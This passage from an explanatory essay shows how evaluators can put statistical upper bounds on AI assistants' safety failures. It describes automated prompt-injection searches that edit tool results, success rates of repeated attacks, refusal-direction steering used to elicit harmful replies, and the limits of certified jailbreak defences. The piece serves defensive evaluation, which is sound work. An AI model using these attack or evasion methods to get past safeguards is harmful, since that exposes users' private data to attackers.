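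Several mistakes can make the bound too low:

- **Related inputs.** Inputs from the same session tend to succeed or fail together. If most failures come from a few sessions, the evaluator should take one input per session.
- **Stopping at a convenient moment.** When Nazeri and colleagues plotted their bounds against the number of samples, the bounds jumped whenever a harmful reply turned up. An evaluator who keeps testing until the bound looks good will tend to stop before a jump, so the sample size should be fixed in advance.
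- **Reusing test inputs.** *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) certifies a model judge on examples kept separate from those used to develop it. A developer who has fixed the assistant's failures on one sample needs a new sample for the bound.
- **A grader that misses failures.** If the grader catches only 80% of failures, the evaluator should divide the bound by 0.8. Adding known failures from the same source to the sample shows how many the grader catches.

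### Replayed logs, simulated tools and written scenarios

For machine-generated inputs, the evaluator can replay logged sessions, imitate the tools, or have a model write new scenarios.

| Method | What it can measure | Main weakness | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed agent logs | The failure rate at the next step of real sessions | The log has no answer if the new model takes a different step | The new model often requests files that the log lacks |
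| Simulated tools | Behaviour over many steps, including new ones | The imitated results may be too tidy or inconsistent | The outgoing model fails at a different rate in the simulator than in real use |
| Model-written scenarios | Whether a failure can occur in situations missing from the logs | The writer decides how common each situation is | The failure rate changes sharply when another model writes the scenarios |

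Replayed logs are the best basis for bounding the failure rate in use, because their inputs come from real traffic. Simulated tools can also support a bound if the simulator reproduces the outgoing model's known failure rate, as in the deployment simulations of Williams and colleagues. The failure rate on written scenarios depends on what the writer chose to include, so it can't support a bound. Written scenarios are better for finding failures that the evaluator can then look for in the logs.

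The essay *Broadening the training set for alignment* argues that most evaluations are only slightly out of distribution, and suggests generating scenarios that vary both the decision a model faces and the incidental details. An evaluator could also vary file formats, session lengths and tool errors.

### Searching with a stated budget

The evaluator needs to search for inputs that cause failures, as well as test random samples. OpenAI researchers Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a way to combine this search with realistic agent tasks in *GPT-Red*. They interrupt an existing task at one tool result or file, let an attacking model edit only a part that an outsider could control, and then let the agent continue. Software and model-based checks reject any edit that a real attacker couldn't make. Without these checks, the search may find attacks that don't work on the real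 product.

Searching for new attacks can reveal failures that a fixed test misses. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in a set from a 2025 competition; the one recorded success was a grading mistake. When GPT-Red searched for new attacks in the same scenarios, it succeeded just under 4% of the time. The true risk could be lower, since the test left out the product's other safeguards. It could also be higher, because OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red, and a different search might find weaknesses that this training did not fix.

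An attack's success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the attacker had. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks got past an older model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If each attempt had independently had a 4.7% chance of success, the rates would have been 38% with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. Some test cases are probably much harder to break than others, so evaluators have to measure the success rate for larger numbers of attempts instead of calculating it from the rate for one.

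The curve also depends on where the attack enters. The technology news site VentureBeat reported that no attack on Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface, the success rate without extra safeguards rose from 17.8% on the first attempt to 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, it still reached 57.1%. VentureBeat also compared documents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, and only Anthropic's showed how success rose with the number of attempts.

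For optimized inputs, the evaluator should report the failure rate at several budgets, along with two controls. The figures in this table are invented and show the share of 100 harmful goals for which at least one attempt succeeded.

| Queries per goal | System under test | Random control | Known-unsafe reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 100 | 2% | 0% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 6% | 0% | 95% |
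| 10,000 | 6% | 0% | 95% |

The random control uses random strings of the same length and in the same place as the searched strings, with the same number of tries but no selection. If these caused as many failures as the searched strings, clutter alone would be enough to make the system fail, so it could fail without an attacker. For a search that produces fluent text, a better control is the attacking model's first drafts, written before it receives any feedback.

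The reference model is a copy with a planted flaw that the same kind of input can trigger, like the positive controls that Kaur recommends for red-teaming.

Even with good controls, a curve may level off only because the search has reached its limit. Wallace and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red attack the same agent on ten tasks. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. An evaluator who had used only GPT-5.5 could have mistaken the stall for robustness in the agent. The number of queries doesn't fully measure effort, because an attacker who learned from each reply succeeded more often than one who made the same number of independent tries. The report should therefore name the search method and state how much compute it used.

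The result of a search also doesn't directly bound the average failure rate. The 6% in the table is the share of goals for which the search succeeded. Because people reuse strings that work, the optimized inputs that reach the system could cause failures far more often than that. Similarly, after an assistant withstood 6,000 attempted attacks, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) warned that this doesn't guarantee safety against a more sophisticated attacker. If the attempts were independent, they would put the success rate of similar attempts below 0.05%, but they don't bound the success rate of better ones.

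### Estimating failures too rare to see

Some failures are too rare for random sampling but still matter at scale. Extrapolating from the worst results in a small test, as Jones and colleagues did, is one way to estimate them. Importance sampling is another. The evaluator draws inputs from an altered distribution G in which failures are more common, then gives each failure a smaller weight to correct for this:

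estimated failure rate = (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / G(xᵢ)] × f(xᵢ)

Here f is 1 if the model fails on input xᵢ and 0 if it doesn't, and P is the distribution the claim is about.

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 tool results is cut off in the middle, and that the assistant reveals a private file on 20% of those and never on the others. The true failure rate is 0.002%. A random sample of 1,000 tool results has a 98% chance of containing no failures. The evaluator instead draws 500 results that are cut off and 500 ordinary ones. About 100 of the cut-off results cause a failure, and each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimate is 100 × 0.0002 / 1,000 = 0.002%, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. Random sampling would need roughly 5 million results for similar precision.

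This works because the evaluator already suspected that cut-off results were dangerous. Suppose the assistant also always fails on empty results, which make up 1 in 5,000 results. The true failure rate is then 0.022%, but there is about a 90% chance that none of the 500 ordinary results is empty, in which case the estimate would still be around 0.002%. The method is correct on average, but most individual estimates would be too low by a factor of about eleven. Evaluators should therefore report an importance-sampling estimate alongside the upper bound from random sampling, not in place of it.

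*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center, compared importance sampling with a method that doesn't require finding a failure. The researchers used each method to estimate how often a random input would make a particular token the most likely output in tiny models with one to four layers. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to establish the true probabilities, which ranged from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Each method could use only 65,536 runs.

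Their alternative, activation extrapolation, runs the model on ordinary random inputs and records its activations just before the output. The main version splits each set of activations into two uncorrelated parts, then pairs every first part with every second part. This turns n inputs into n² artificial sets of activations, and the estimate is the share of them that would give the rare output. This estimate assumes that the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

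Importance sampling was more accurate than extrapolation in these experiments, and both did better than random sampling. Wu and Hilton remained interested in extrapolation because it could work even when nobody can find an example of the behaviour. For instance, a cryptographic hash function scrambles an input into a code. It is practically impossible to find an input that gives a chosen code, but easy to estimate how often a random input would. It is still not known whether extrapolation can do anything similar for the harmful behaviour of a large model.

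More recently, *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* applied importance sampling to a model's replies. It pushes the activations of a copy of the model against the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues identified, which makes harmful replies more likely. It then samples replies from the copy and weights each by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000.

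The researchers also sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests, without a jailbreak. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it always chose the most probable token, but 74.0% at least once in 10,000 random samples. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. Errors by the judge could inflate such results. Even if every reply were harmless, a judge that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 would raise at least one false alarm for 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that this judge was more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's replies, but an evaluator should have people read the flagged replies.

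Small changes in wording had large effects. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply was about 5 in a trillion for one request and 1.5 in 1,000 for an ordinary paraphrase of it. A precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the risk from a paraphrase. The method also requires access to the model's internals, and the researchers tested it only on single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering.

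All these methods need a specified input distribution. Wu and Hilton chose each token independently, which makes P(x) easy to calculate but produces inputs unlike real traffic. The work on tail risks used a fixed list of requests and their paraphrases. *Lumos* (2025) has the evaluator write the distribution as a program, then draws independent samples from it and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound. Other people can inspect and dispute the program more easily than a vague phrase like "typical tool output", but the bound covers only what the program generates.

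### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that it works on every input in a defined set, including inputs that a search might find. A worst-case claim needs this kind of evidence. The set is often all texts within a certain number of changes from a given text, and that number is the certified radius. *CluCERT* (2025) defines the radius as the number of words that someone can change without altering a classifier's label. *AdaptDel* (2025) adapts the radius to the length of the input.

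Such a set can be enormous and still contain only a tiny fraction of possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^29 ways to replace up to five tokens in a 20-token prompt. That is about 10^-71 of all 20-token strings, and all of them are close to the original prompt. The guarantee also covers only the classifier's label, so it doesn't mean that a chatbot's free-form answer will be safe.

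Erase-and-check deletes tokens from the end of a prompt one at a time, up to a limit, and runs a safety filter on each shortened version. If an attacker adds a suffix within the limit to a harmful request, one of these versions is the original request. The defence is therefore guaranteed to catch such attacks at least as often as the filter catches harmful requests without a suffix, however the attacker found the suffix. The published guarantees for two filters were 92% and 99%.

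SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each, and takes a majority vote on the model's responses. Its original proof assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of characters in its suffix have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) argues that this assumption rarely holds, and replaces it with a limit on the chance that an attack still succeeds after that many changes, estimated from measured attacks. The resulting guarantee is more realistic, but it depends on future attacks behaving like the measured ones.

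None of these proofs covers a fluent prompt whose harmful meaning is spread throughout the text. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested 100 such prompts on six open models. The prompts succeeded 13.3% of the time with no defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check, however many tokens it deleted. These results don't contradict the proofs, but they do mean that a certificate against optimized suffixes can't replace tests on human-written text.

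An evaluator should also check that a proof supports the radius reported. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, hide a random share of a prompt's tokens, have a model classify the rest as something to refuse or answer, and take a majority vote over many repetitions. They report an average radius of 14.6 token edits when they keep 70% of the tokens. But their theorem uses a weaker condition than their proof derives:

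- Proof: lead > 2 × (1 − ρ)
- Theorem: lead > 1 − 2ρ

The lead is the winning label's share of the votes minus the other label's, and ρ is the chance that a random selection contains no edited tokens. With 70% of tokens kept, ρ is 0.3 for a single edit, so the proof requires a lead of more than 1.4. The largest possible lead is 1, so the proof can't certify even one edit at this setting. With only 10% of tokens kept, the proof could certify up to six edits, but the model scored 34.2% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 68.3% with 90% kept. In testing, the defence reduced the success rate of one well-known attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this result is not a guarantee.

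Other guarantees concern the replies to a single prompt. *BEAVER* (2025) calculates both a lower and an upper bound on the chance that a reply meets a written specification, whereas the guided search of Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound on the chance of harm. BEAVER tracks the probability of the replies it hasn't yet examined, so its bounds account for them. An evaluator could use this for a fixed instruction that a system processes thousands of times a day, but would need a separate argument for any other prompt.

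### Combining the bounds

Suppose the assistant's logs show that 90% of its inputs are chat and 9.9% are agent inputs, such as tool results and other agents' messages. The evaluator assumes that the remaining 0.1% are optimized and that the assistant fails on all of them. The evaluator then multiplies each source's share by the upper bound on its failure rate to get its contribution to the total.

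| Source | Share of inputs | Test result | 95% upper bound | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 90% | 0 failures in 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.090% |
| Agent inputs | 9.9% | 2 failures in 1,000 | 0.63% | 0.062% |
| Optimized inputs | 0.1% | Assumed always to fail | 100% | 0.100% |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.25% |

The bounds for chat and agent inputs each have at most a 5% chance of being too low. The chance that at least one is too low is at most 10%, so the total holds with at least 90% confidence. For 95% joint confidence, the evaluator would apply a Bonferroni correction and calculate each bound at 97.5% confidence. This raises the bounds to 0.12% for chat inputs and 0.72% for agent inputs, and the total to 0.28%.

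The optimized inputs account for about 40% of the total, although they are only one in a thousand inputs. Even if unlimited testing showed that the assistant never fails on chat and fails on exactly 0.2% of agent inputs, the total would still be 0.12%.

A total of 0.25% is also a weak result for a system that holds private files. It is 25 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 in the earlier example of a claim about the average. To support that claim, the evaluator would need about 30,000 tests without a failure for chat alone, a much lower failure rate on agent inputs, and good evidence that optimized inputs are far rarer than 1 in 1,000.

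The report should give the bound for each source as well as the total, so that readers can weight the bounds by their own mix of inputs. For a customer whose inputs are 60% agent inputs, 39.9% chat and 0.1% optimized, the same tests give a total bound of 0.52%.

### When the smallest share is unknown

The 0.1% share of optimized inputs is the least certain number in the calculation. This table varies it while keeping the ratio of chat to agent inputs the same.

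| Share of optimized inputs | Bound on the total failure rate | Part of the bound due to optimized inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 6% |
| 0.1% | 0.25% | 40% |
| 1% | 1.15% | 87% |
| 5% | 5.14% | 97% |

If the share of optimized inputs could be anything, its bound is 100% and the evaluator can make no claim about the total. The evaluator can tighten this bound by sampling the logs. If reviewers examine 3,000 random inputs and find no optimized ones, the share is below 0.10% with 95% confidence. The total then depends on three uncertain bounds instead of two, which lowers its guaranteed joint confidence to 85%. Reviewers will also overlook some fluent optimized inputs, and the share could rise quickly if someone publishes a working attack. The evaluator should therefore state the share at which the claim stops applying. For example, optimized inputs must stay below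 about 0.85% to keep the total below 1%.

The evaluator can also replace the assumption that the assistant always fails on optimized inputs. Suppose that half of these inputs are harmful requests with a short suffix, and that erase-and-check stops 99% of that half. The bound for optimized inputs then falls from 100% to 50.5%, and the total falls from 0.25% to 0.20%. The evaluator would need evidence that half of the optimized inputs take this form, and that the filter stops 99% of the ones attackers actually send.

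### Wording the claim

The wording should also make clear what counts as one input. An agent session contains many inputs, so a reader who mistook the rate per input for a rate per session would badly underestimate the risk. The coding sessions in *TraceLab* averaged about 82 model runs each. At that length, a failure rate of 0.63% per input would allow a failure in up to 52% of sessions.

For the invented assistant, with the search results from the earlier table, the claim could read:

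> On inputs like those in the service's logs for October 2026, version 4 of the assistant discloses a private file to someone without permission on at most 0.25% of inputs, with at least 90% joint confidence. One input is the full context for one run of the model, at the temperature used in the product. The limit assumes that 90% of inputs are chat, 9.9% are agent inputs and 0.1% are optimized inputs, and that the assistant fails on every optimized input. The developer has not confirmed the share of optimized inputs; if it is 1%, the limit is 1.15%. Random samples produced 0 failures in 3,000 chat inputs (upper bound 0.10%) and 2 failures in 1,000 agent inputs, each drawn from a different session (upper bound 0.63%). Both bounds are one-sided, at 95% confidence. In a separate search with up to 10,000 queries for each of 100 goals, optimized inputs caused a disclosure for 6 goals and random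 strings for none. The same search succeeded for 95 goals against a copy with a planted flaw. A stronger search may find more failures. The claim does not give a failure rate per session. It no longer applies if the model, its instructions or its tools change, if a new source can write to the system, or if optimized inputs exceed 0.1% of traffic.
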